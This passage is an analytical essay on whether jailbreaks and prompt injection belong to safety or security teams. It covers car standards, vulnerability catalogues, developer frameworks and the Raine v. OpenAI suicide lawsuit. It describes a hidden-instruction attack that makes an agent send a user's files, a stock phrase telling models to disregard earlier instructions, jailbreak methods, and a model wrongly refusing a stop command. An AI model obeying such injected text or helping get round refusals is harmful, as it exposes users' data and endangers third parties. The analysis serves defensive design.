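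For a language model, the triggering condition is usually something in the text it receives. ISO allows for several conditions that build up gradually, which fits the long conversation in Case A.

**Reasonably foreseeable misuse.** ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in a system's performance. The person in Case A, for example, relies on a general chatbot in a crisis. Developers should expect this even if they tell users not to do it.

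In Case C, the asset is the agent's faithfulness to its user's instructions, and the attacker is the author of the web page. The user is like the motorist who gets hurt when a stranger interferes with the car.

The two teams would then divide the three cases roughly as follows.

| Case | What a safety team would do | What a security team would do |
|---|---|---|
| A: dangerous advice to a distressed person | List the advice as a hazardous behaviour, test long conversations in ordinary language, improve the training, and direct people in crisis to human help | Very little, beyond checking that no outsider's text influenced the conversation |
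| B: a jailbreak by an account holder who wants to hurt others | Nothing, if it follows ISO's definition of misuse, although it could still correct the weakness in the model | Work out who would try this and how hard it would be, have testers attempt it, and watch for accounts that do it |
| C: hidden instructions on a web page | Ask what the agent could do wrong for any reason, and require the user's approval before it sends files | Treat every page the agent reads as a possible attack path, and limit what the agent can reach while reading it |

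In Case C the two teams do complementary work, much as two teams of car engineers would with a sticker on a road sign. Case A clearly belongs to one team, but the division does not settle Case B.

### Two ways to place Case B

Case B resembles feature abuse, which none of the car standards clearly covers. The driver who fakes a hand on the wheel and the account holder who disguises a request are both legitimate users trying to defeat a safeguard. The account holder also intends to hurt somebody, and ISO's definition of misuse separately excludes intent to harm.

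Some classifications of AI risk avoid the difficulty by putting people like the account holder in a separate category. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which combines many earlier lists, separates "malicious actors & misuse" from attacks on AI systems and from failures of the systems themselves. This works for a catalogue, but a company with a safety team and a security team still has to assign the case to someone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also treats misuse separately and says that in such cases the system "may function exactly as designed". That is true if the developer never tried to prevent the harmful use, but in Case B the developer trained the model to refuse, and it did not.

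One repair is to stop excluding harmful intent from foreseeable misuse. Any harmful request that a developer should expect would then count, and nobody would have to guess the account holder's motive. The safety team would treat the request's wording as a triggering condition and the answer as hazardous behaviour, and the developer could not dismiss the failure by blaming the user. The *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* sets a precedent by applying the ISO 21448 process to attacks on a car's sensors. However, the word "foreseeable" would then do little to limit the developer's responsibility. Developers now know that people try to jailbreak chatbots, so every jailbreak is foreseeable in a general sense, including one that takes an expert months to find. The safety team would also need new skills, since hazard analysis provides little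 guidance on people who are trying to cause harm.

The other repair is to widen the definition of attack so that anyone who deliberately gets around a safeguard counts as an attacker, even when using their own account. The developer could then adopt the monitoring and incident response that ISO/SAE 21434 requires. But it would have to tell deliberate evasion from innocent use, and the wording of a request is often not enough to do that. It would probably need to monitor accounts and check identities, and some novelists and honest testers would be treated as attackers.

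Ratings of attack feasibility might also be less useful to the security team than they are for cars. An attacker needs no equipment beyond a keyboard and can try a public chatbot at any time, so the scores for equipment and window of opportunity in the standard's example method would be the same for almost every jailbreak. Widening the definition of attack would still not cover a person who asks for harmful help in plain words and gets it. That person has not evaded anything, although the harm may be the same as in Case B.

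### The missing intended use

Both repairs require someone to decide which requests break the rules, and the car standards offer less help with that. ISO judges feature abuse against the intended use, which is easier to state for a car than for a language model. A driver-assistance system has a manual and an "operational design domain", the specific conditions in which its makers designed it to work. At the highest level of driving automation this domain is unlimited, but the car's task is still only driving. A general-purpose model can write poems, explain chemistry and plan a holiday, and its developer sells it partly because customers will find uses that nobody planned.

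A developer can specify which uses of a model are forbidden, although Siu and colleagues treat safety training as only an approximation of the line between allowed and forbidden goals. Forbidding uses works for clear cases, such as help with building a weapon. It works less well for a question about toxic chemicals that could come from a student or a poisoner, because a general-purpose model has no ordinary purpose to compare the question with.

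The right behaviour also depends on where the model is used. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested four language models in an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into control of the car. They gave each model 30 commands for highways, intersections and parking, and one model refused an instruction to stop. Refusal is often a safeguard in a chatbot but can be a hazard in a moving car. The researchers present the test as evidence that such failures exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. They also note that a car maker has no control over the data or training of a model bought from an AI company, whereas earlier machine learning parts were generally built for a particular environment.

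ISO 21448 sets out a process for parts whose supplier does not know which vehicle they will go into. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to software that plans a car's path. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how the part will operate, its known insufficiencies and what triggers them. The car maker then checks that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle. An AI developer could give its customers a similar document, and a bank building a customer service assistant could check that the assumptions hold for that use.

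The arrangement should work best when the model's job is narrow. For language models in driver assistance, *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) reports that researchers already commonly discuss designs under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the cybersecurity standard together. A supplier of path-planning software knows that its part will plan paths. But when an AI developer offers the public an all-purpose chatbot under its own name, no later company narrows the use, and a jailbreaker can go to that chatbot instead of a narrower product.

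### A rough boundary with named owners

Supporters of the division can reply that car makers manage with an imperfect boundary too. Their standards leave feature abuse without a clear owner, yet NHTSA still acted against the seller of the Autopilot Buddy. A company that assigns Case B to the less suitable team could still do better than one where nobody reads the report because each team assumes the other is handling it, since a team that reads a misfiled report can forward it.

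The boundary could also depend on whether a request is disguised, rather than on intent. Maple and colleagues call tests with plain requests safety evaluation and tests with disguised requests jailbreak evaluation. A company could likewise assign plain requests to its safety team and disguised ones to its security team. This rule would be easier to apply than one about motives, but it would differ from the division Lin and colleagues propose. A poisoner's plain request would go to the safety team, and a novelist's disguised request would go to the security team.

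This division works only if both the safety and security teams do their work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and leaves out security because ISO 21448 excludes attacks. The exclusion kept the task manageable, but a car maker would still need someone to write the security part.

Safety and security work are also harder to separate in a language model than in a car, because both teams may need to retrain the same model. Lin and colleagues want separate definitions of safety and security, but they warn that a safety fix can introduce a new security weakness, and they recommend shared risk management and incident response. A company with two teams would therefore have to repeat both teams' tests after each retraining, whichever team asked for it.

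## The case for treating jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities

Some researchers would assign Case B, in which an account holder words a request to avoid a refusal, to the security team. They reason that a jailbreaker looks for a weakness in the model, exploits it, and looks for another when the developer repairs the first. Security engineers have dealt with people like this for decades, so on this view AI developers should borrow their methods.

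### An opponent who keeps looking

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks the defender has never seen and so has had no time to prepare for. In both cases the attacker may need only one way in. The search also takes little effort, because bloggers maintain lists of working jailbreaks and an attacker can have a second language model write variations automatically. For 22 months, until July 2024, one short phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions could override the operator's instructions on OpenAI's leading models.

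Williams-King and colleagues think defenders are losing partly because developers add refusal training only after the model has learned most of its abilities. They compare this to how networks on the internet tell each other where to send traffic. The system's designers did not plan for security, so a dishonest network operator can announce a false route and divert other people's data. Replacing the system would be very expensive, so engineers have had to add protection on top of it.

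If jailbreaks are a security problem, red-team testing applies, and so do other security practices:

- A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. The one that Siu and colleagues wrote for AI agents assumes that attackers may know the operator's instructions and the agent's tools, but usually can't see other users' private data.
- Layered defence means using several safeguards, since any one of them may fail.
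- Disclosure schemes let outsiders report weaknesses to the developer.

Industry security staff, researchers, lawyers and government officials took a similar view at a workshop in July 2022. Most supported extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI before inventing new ones, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023). They also wanted security researchers to consult people who work on bias and robustness.

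### How three catalogues classify the attacks

Security teams use public catalogues to describe the same problem in the same words. Three of these catalogues cover attacks on language models, and they differ on whether a jailbreak needs its own category.

On August 3, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, released a new edition of its list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models. "Prompt Injection" is first, as in the previous two editions, and none of the ten entries has "jailbreak" in its name. The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, called jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. The other two catalogues are MITRE ATLAS, a list of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, and the NIST taxonomy.

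| Catalogue | Category for prompt injection | Category for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | "Prompt Injection" | None of its own; the 2025 edition included jailbreaks under "Prompt Injection" |
| MITRE ATLAS | "LLM Prompt Injection" | "LLM Jailbreak" |
| NIST | "Indirect prompt injection" if the text is in content the model reads, "direct prompting attack" if the main user writes it | "Direct prompting attack" |

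All three therefore list jailbreaks among attacks, which supports the security position. But a problem can be on the OWASP list without needing an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 definition of prompt injection covers input from a "legitimate user" or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The long conversation in Case A might meet that definition, although the distressed person is not attacking anything. "Misinformation", seventh on the list, covers a model that gets things wrong without being attacked.

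The 2026 ranking also offers a rough check on how well security workers' fears match recorded harm. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) by Respan, which sells testing tools, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. These incidents determined a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners determined the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incidents alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

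OWASP says the count for prompt injection is low because companies defend hard against it and few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it. The incident record can't show which explanation is right, so prompt injection's first-place ranking rests mainly on the judgement of people whose job is to stop attacks.

### Why prompt injection fits best

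Case C, the web page with hidden instructions, has most of the features of an ordinary security attack, including an outside attacker and a victim who loses files. It also exploits a familiar weakness, the same confusion between instructions and data that SQL injection relies on.

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. When a website looks up a name that a customer types, for example, the program sends the database a command with a blank for the name, and sends the customer's text separately. The database has already interpreted the command, so it treats the text as a name even if the text looks like a command.

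The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber defence, warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can mislead people about the remedy. A database has a firm rule about which part of its input is the command. A language model has no such rule, because it takes in the operator's instructions, the user's request and any web page as one run of text and predicts what comes next. The NCSC therefore thinks developers may never prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 entry makes the same point, explaining that there is no clean equivalent of a parameterised query. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* mentions a different comparison, with social engineering, because the attacker uses plain language to trick the system, much as a fraudster tricks an employee.

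The NCSC prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer powers can trick into using its powers for them. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee without access to salary records asks an agent that has access to show them. If the agent complies, it has lent the employee its access. In Case C, the agent similarly lends the author of a web page its access to the user's files. Programmers can often fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC expects language models to remain open to confusion, so it advises designers to reduce the damage a confused model can do.

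OWASP gives much the same advice. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's recommendation to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled. In Case C, limiting the agent's access and asking for the user's approval both serve this purpose.

The advice helps much less with Case B. The account holder wants text that could help hurt people, and no permission setting makes that text harmless once the account holder has read it. A designer can put an output filter between the model and the account holder, but the filter has to make the same judgement that the model got wrong.

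### Broken authority and forbidden goals

Siu and colleagues formally distinguish injection from jailbreaking. In their framework, an agent's action is secure only if four conditions hold. The agent must pursue a permitted task, and each action must serve that task. An instruction must come from an authenticated source unless the resulting action serves the task anyway. Information may flow only where the permissions allow, so an agent that learns one user's grocery budget must not mention it to another user.

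In a jailbreak, the user asks an agent to pursue an objective that nobody can authorise. An injection breaks the order of authority among instructions, by letting a stranger's text override the user's instructions or the user's instructions override the operator's. The two therefore need different defences, and Siu and colleagues note that an agent that resists jailbreaks may still be open to direct injection.

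The framework's definition of a jailbreak also helps with a case that the division between safety and security left open, in which someone asks for harmful help in plain words and gets it. The definition depends on the objective, so a plain request with a forbidden objective counts as a jailbreak too. Nobody has to guess at motives, because the framework derives the objective from the text of the request. A novelist and a poisoner who send the same words would therefore get the same verdict. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it is odd for a security definition to leave out the adversary's intent.

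The framework even covers cases with no adversary. In one example, a cooking agent told to buy ingredients notices that the recipe recommends a certain pan and adds the pan to the cart. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation because the agent went beyond its task, although a safety engineer would call it a malfunction. Their definitions describe the information a perfect check would need, such as which piece of text caused an action, and existing defences can only estimate it.

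### Three objections

Supporters of the security view can argue that a jailbreak is an attack even though the user is authorised, because security has always had to deal with insiders. A hospital clerk may have a valid password and still have no right to read a neighbour's medical file. Similarly, permission to use a chatbot isn't permission to use it for everything. Siu and colleagues count authenticated users who write malicious prompts as attackers.

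This reply seems right in principle, but the clerk is much easier to stop. A computer can compare the clerk's name with a list of the files the clerk may open. To stop the account holder, it has to judge what a request means, and the jailbreak is designed to mislead that judgement. It is also less clear what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues point out that wearing sunglasses makes facial recognition harder, yet few people would call this an attack. The same is true of a user who rewords a harmless question after the model wrongly refuses it.

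Another objection is that a typical jailbreak leaves the developer's data, weights and service intact, so it may not damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, the properties that security engineers traditionally protect. One reply is to interpret integrity broadly. Siu and colleagues say an attacker violates integrity by making an agent pursue objectives outside its authorised scope. NIST lists misuse enablement as a separate attacker aim, which suggests that its staff did not think the older aims covered the case well.

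Another reply does not depend on the three traditional properties. Musser and colleagues use a definition from a guide to vulnerability disclosure, in which a vulnerability is any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. A jailbreak meets this definition if the developer's rule against helping with weapons is a security policy. But a developer could also call its rule against rude jokes a security policy, which would make the security team responsible for rude jokes. A company that uses this definition still has to decide which rules are serious enough to count.

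The last objection is that no patch can fix the whole class of vulnerabilities. When a company finds an ordinary software flaw, it can usually correct the code and send customers an update. Musser and colleagues explain that this often fails for AI because the weakness comes from a complex interaction between the training data and the training method. The repair may require retraining the model, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and may not work. If a company retrains often, weaknesses may also come and go between versions. Musser and colleagues therefore expect some developers to leave systems online with known weaknesses, and to reduce the risk instead of removing it.

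Supporters of the security view can answer that security engineers are used to threats they don't expect to patch for good, such as the attempts to evade spam filters that have gone on for decades. Williams-King and colleagues give the more technical example of memory corruption. In some older programming languages, a program with a list of 100 numbers may accidentally write to a 101st place and change an unrelated value stored next to the list. Attackers can use such mistakes to take over a computer. Despite decades of defensive research, memory errors still account for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Williams-King and colleagues think the problem ends only when programmers prove their code correct or use a language that rules out such mistakes.

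They hope for something similar in AI, and expect attackers to keep winning until developers find more principled defences. One can at least imagine such a defence against prompt injection, namely a system in which a stranger's text cannot direct the agent's tools. It is harder to imagine one against jailbreaks. The account holder is entitled to give the model instructions, and a harmful request is also an instruction, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would let it through.

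### Whether companies should care

Some people in the security industry accept that jailbreaks are attacks but doubt that they are important. The central claim of an undated post by the security firm Blue41 is "Companies do not care about jailbreaking," and the firm adds that it cannot entirely disagree.

Attackers can more easily download a capable open model from which someone has already removed the refusals than write clever prompts, and the downloaded model has no filters either. Zhang and colleagues add that the provider's terms of service and usage logs don't carry over to a model on someone's own computer. An attacker who modifies a model once also doesn't need to find a new jailbreak whenever the provider improves its defences.

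A jailbroken chatbot mostly provides information that people could find through search engines, textbooks or online communities. If the only result is a screenshot of a chatbot writing something offensive, the company suffers some embarrassment, but nobody loses data or money.

Both reasons depend on the state of the technology. The first is strong only while freely available models are about as capable as closed ones, and the second only while models add little to what is already public. The latest works Blue41 cites are from 2024, and the firm expects the position to change as models become more capable and take over tasks such as payments and software engineering. A jailbreak can then lead to actions as well as text.

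Even then, a company might have less reason to worry about Case B than about Case C. In Case C the victim is a customer, who will complain. In Case B the victims are strangers who may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A security team that measures its success by the company's own losses could reasonably put jailbreaks near the bottom of its list. Leal (2025) warns in *Security methods, safety goals* that a security team left to itself tends to concentrate on breaches, and recommends that testers use the methods of security but measure results by the harm they prevent. Leal tested 24 models set up as company chatbots with identical guardrails and got past them in every model, with success rates from a few percent to well over 60 percent.

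### The UK institute's change of name

In February 2025, the British government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, to the AI Security Institute. The institute's new focus is serious risks from people who misuse AI, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The government also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including the production of child sexual abuse images. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

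Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the aim was for the institute to protect the public from people who would use AI to attack the country's institutions and way of life. The government also argued that public trust in AI would help the economy grow. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with an announcement that removed topics from its remit.

Critics objected mainly to the government's explicit exclusion of bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, was concerned that this might leave many harms to people unaddressed. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants, for example, can do a lot of damage without anyone attacking it. Leal has a similar worry about the word "security" in general, and lists deceptive persuasion and AI agents that pursue the wrong goals among the problems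 it may lead people to neglect. The government could answer that other bodies already enforce discrimination law, and that a small institute with rare technical skills should focus on the most dangerous misuse.

The word "security" in the institute's new name also means something different from what it means to a company's security team, since the institute is meant to protect the public. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon clearly falls within the institute's remit, even if it leaves the developer's own systems untouched.

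## The case for treating jailbreaks as safety failures of the product

On the safety view, a harmful answer is a failure of the product, whatever the motive behind the request. In Case B, an account holder words a request to avoid a refusal and gets help with harming others. Those people would be in the same danger if the model gave the same help to someone who asked plainly.

The large developers have all seen people try to get round their safeguards, so they can expect more attempts. A maker that expects a kind of misuse should design for it, much as Tesla had to improve its check on drivers who were ignoring its instructions. This does not excuse the user, since a court can convict a poisoner who used a chatbot and still find that the chatbot was badly designed. But banning the user's account is not enough to deal with a jailbreak, because someone else may send the same prompt.

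### Where developers file jailbreaks

The largest developers publish frameworks for handling their models' most dangerous abilities. In the 2025 editions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all listed resistance to jailbreaks among their measures against misuse. They used "security" mainly for protecting the model's weights and the company's own systems from theft. Developers revise these documents often, so the headings below, which are from 2025, may have changed.

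| Framework | Heading that covers jailbreaks | Heading that covers theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "Deployment Standard" | "Security Standard" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Safeguards against malicious users" | "Security controls" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Deployment Mitigations" | "Security Mitigations" |

The level of its Deployment Standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 required the company to make the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse. OpenAI listed jailbreak-resistant refusals alongside user monitoring and special access for trusted customers. Google DeepMind's deployment measures included safety training and filters, and the company was to write a safety case before a general release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly separates safety measures from security measures.

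The headings support the safety position, but less than they seem to. OpenAI's heading refers to an adversary. Anthropic's standard called for a threat model, red-team testing and quick repair of new jailbreaks, all of which come from security engineering. So the developers put jailbreaks in a separate category from theft but did not treat them as accidents.

Outsiders do not always use the developers' labels either. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the US advocacy group ARI, calls the measures Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 "security protocols" and gives retraining, filters and access limits as examples. Anthropic's policy classed measures of this kind under deployment.

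The frameworks also cover only the most severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They would not cover the dangerous advice in Case A or most of what ordinary jailbreaks produce. For those harms, a developer relies on its usage rules and its instructions about how the model should behave.

### Whose instructions count

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe prompt injection as a failure of "instruction authority", meaning the system's ability to tell whose instructions it should follow. They argue that calling it a new security bug misses the main problem, even though the safety label seems a poor fit for text that a stranger plants on purpose and gains from.

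Kasneci and Kasneci begin with the mixture of material that AI systems now process, including emails, search results, logs, stored memories and the output of other companies' tools. A system that fails to separate instructions from data may lose track of which instructions in this mixture have authority, and an attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in a document. They therefore see the exploit as a symptom of an existing fault, and blocking one hidden command does not fix that fault.

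The same fault could do damage without an attacker. Suppose a manager emails a colleague, asking them to delete last year's files, and copies in someone whose AI agent reads their inbox. An agent that can't tell whom the instruction is for might delete its own user's files. A security team looking for malicious text would find none, but a safety team asking how the agent could behave dangerously might well have listed this as a hazard.

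Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the model propose actions and a separate system decide whether to allow them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need an independent check. If the system could not establish where an instruction came from, it would block the action. In Case C, the agent might still follow the hidden text and propose sending the user's files to a stranger, but the separate system would stop it.

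The paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how often such failures happen. Its diagnosis also does not settle which team should do the work. Britain's NCSC, which Kasneci and Kasneci cite, reached much the same diagnosis from the security side, and outside checks on permissions are a standard security measure. Treating the missing boundary as a safety failure adds a reason to fix it before anyone has attacked it.

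The argument does not apply to Case B, where the account holder is entitled to give instructions. Kasneci and Kasneci make a separate point, relevant to jailbreaks and to Case A, that risk can build up over a long conversation in which no single message looks alarming. They therefore want developers to assess whole conversations, not just each reply.

### Raine v. OpenAI

A California lawsuit raises this problem of long conversations and the question of who is responsible when a safeguard fails. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

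The parents allege that the chatbot encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him harmful information. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, includes claims of negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The firm argues that the design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users about it.

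The design claim concerns OpenAI's instructions to the model. According to the family, ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm, and in February 2025 it removed the subject from its list of disallowed content. The family also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but triggered no intervention, although the company already used firm refusals to protect copyright. If these allegations are right, the main fault resembles what ISO 21448 calls a gap in the specification, because the model followed instructions that were inadequate.

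OpenAI responded in a November 2025 filing that attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company pointed out that its terms forbid users from asking for advice about self-harm.

OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

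The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The amended complaint, filed before OpenAI's answer, made a similar argument. The family says the logs show that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange, so there was often no safeguard to get round. The family also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people how easily users could circumvent the safeguards that did exist.

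OpenAI had offered another explanation, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The family calls this a distraction from the change in the rules, but also uses it against the company, because such conversations are an ordinary use of a chatbot.

Both sides' accounts can be partly true, in which case the label depends on which messages are considered. Adam was the person harmed, as in Case A. Any request he worded to avoid a refusal would resemble Case B in method, though he had no wish to hurt anyone else. The safety position does not require settling the label before deciding who should fix the problem, because a developer can expect some distressed teenagers to reword a question after a refusal.

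Much depends on the word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's answer. Most of the other words in that list mean that Adam did something the company did not want or allow. ISO 21448 would have the maker examine that kind of use if it was reasonably foreseeable. OpenAI's terms show what it wanted users to do, but they are only indirect evidence of what it should have expected them to do.

The claims in Raine remain allegations, and the case is now one of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) dates the coordination hearing to January 30, 2026, and lists Raine as one of five wrongful death claims in the motion to combine the first eight cases.

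*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits on October 14, 2026, which the group expects to join the proceeding. The same day, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits, following one by Florida in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and the complaints mention that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. Under that charge, a weak safeguard is evidence of a false promise, even if the person who got past it broke the rules.

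### Foreseeable misuse in American and European law

Product liability law in the United States is mainly state law, and the Raine complaint sets out California's two tests for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when somebody uses it in an "intended or reasonably foreseeable manner", or if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. The family argues that ChatGPT fails both tests.

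Under California's standard jury instructions, a user's misuse of a product is a complete defence for the maker only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Lesser fault by the user may reduce the damages. Breaking the terms of service is therefore not decisive in itself, because people often break such terms and companies know it.

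OpenAI also disputes that these rules apply to a chatbot. In three Florida suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, strict product liability would not cover jailbreaks, though negligence claims might.

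The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, leaves less room for that dispute because it expressly counts software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. Courts must consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use" when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Unlike ISO 21448, the preamble does not explicitly exclude harmful intent, but a jailbreak by a would-be poisoner is hard to describe as reasonable.

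The poisoner's victims may not need to describe it that way. Under the directive, a maker's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of somebody who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. In Case B, an injured stranger could argue that the weak refusal was a defect and that the account holder was such a third party. In Case C, the user whose files went to a stranger could make a similar argument about the author of the web page, if the directive covers that kind of loss. The injured person's own fault can reduce liability, though, and a European court would probably consider that rule on facts like those in Raine.

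One part of the directive resembles OpenAI's argument in Florida. Under the preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book, for example. A chatbot's answer is information, but it comes from software that determines what to produce for a particular person. A claimant would probably argue that the defect is in the software, and a developer that the complaint is about the content. American courts face much the same choice between software and content.

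### How much a maker can be expected to prevent

A determined adversary may spend weeks looking for a way past a safeguard and lie about their purpose. In a filing about the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is hard to see how anyone could offer a general-purpose model to the public if developers had to answer for everything such people do with it.

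The safety position doesn't need such a strict rule. Foreseeability and risk-benefit weighing both allow for limits on what a maker must do, and security engineers have a practical way to think about those limits. ARI explains that they aim to make attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that most people give up or fail. It gives the example of five safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks. If the safeguards fail independently, an attack has a 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, chance of getting past all five.

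Assuming that the safeguards fail independently is optimistic, since a filter can share the model's weaknesses. If all five failed on exactly the same attacks, their combined failure rate would be 10%, the same as for a single safeguard. A developer would have to test the safeguards together to find the actual rate. It could then reasonably be held responsible for a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a public list, but perhaps not for one that took an expert months to develop.

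A better safeguard would not always have helped. If a user asked only innocuous questions whose answers are in any library, refusing to answer might have changed nothing, and it would be hard to call the answers a defect.

Stricter refusal also makes the product worse for people with ordinary reasons to ask. In October 2025, Altman wrote that the restrictions OpenAI had introduced because of mental health concerns made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". The Raine complaint reproduces the post as evidence against the company, but his point is sound. A flat refusal could also be bad for a person in distress who has nobody else to talk to at that moment, which is presumably part of the reason for an instruction to keep listening.

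The drawbacks depend on which safeguard the developer chooses. After the Raine suit, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if the company's system determines that a teenager may be in distress. Measures like these do not affect most adults' conversations. Safety engineers also have a reason to count wrongful refusals, because a refusal can be dangerous, as when the driving assistant refused an instruction to stop. A security team that measures success by the number of blocked attacks has less reason to notice wrongful refusals.

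*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a machine learning workshop, argues that many safety tests do not match developers' current policies, which have moved away from judgmental refusals. A test may then count an answer that the developer now allows as a successful attack. Training the model to pass such a test would make it refuse more than the policy requires.

The other worry about the safety label is that a team used to accidents may forget that attackers adapt. Hazard analysis rates a danger partly by how often it arises, but a wording that one person discovers today may be in wide use tomorrow. A safety team that tested a fixed list of harmful requests and then moved on would miss that change. The developers' frameworks suggest that the label doesn't have to have this effect, since Anthropic put red-team testing and quick repair under its Deployment Standard. Smaller companies that build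 products on another company's model may not have the staff to do the same.

Concentrating on clever attackers also leaves gaps in the research. According to the same workshop talk, studies of worst-case adversaries with advanced technical methods make up a disproportionate share of jailbreak research, and researchers have mostly ignored adversarial conversations that run over many turns. People can hold such conversations without any technical skill.

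## The case for one process that covers accident and attack

A developer that divides its work by intent has to decide whether a failure is an accident or an attack before it knows which team should deal with it. Supporters of a joint process instead list the losses that must not happen, such as a stranger getting hold of a user's files, and then look for every way each loss could happen, by accident or on purpose.

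Using one process for accidents and attacks suits a broad definition of safety that began in the US defence industry after the Second World War. Under this definition, safety is freedom from losses, and the people with a stake in a system decide what counts as a loss. Injury counts, and pollution, a failed mission or damage to a company's reputation may too. The definition covers losses from any cause, so it includes security.

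### Older ways of relating the two fields

Rushby's 1993 survey, *Critical System Properties*, already called the relationship between safety and security "much debated". It describes one tradition that groups both under "dependability", a term Jean-Claude Laprie introduced to cover reliability, safety, security and other properties. In this tradition, a failure is any departure from the service a system should provide. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a design mistake, a broken part or improper operation, and it can exist for a long time before something activates it. A language model's unreliable refusal is a fault in this sense, whether a distressed teenager or a poisoner activates it.

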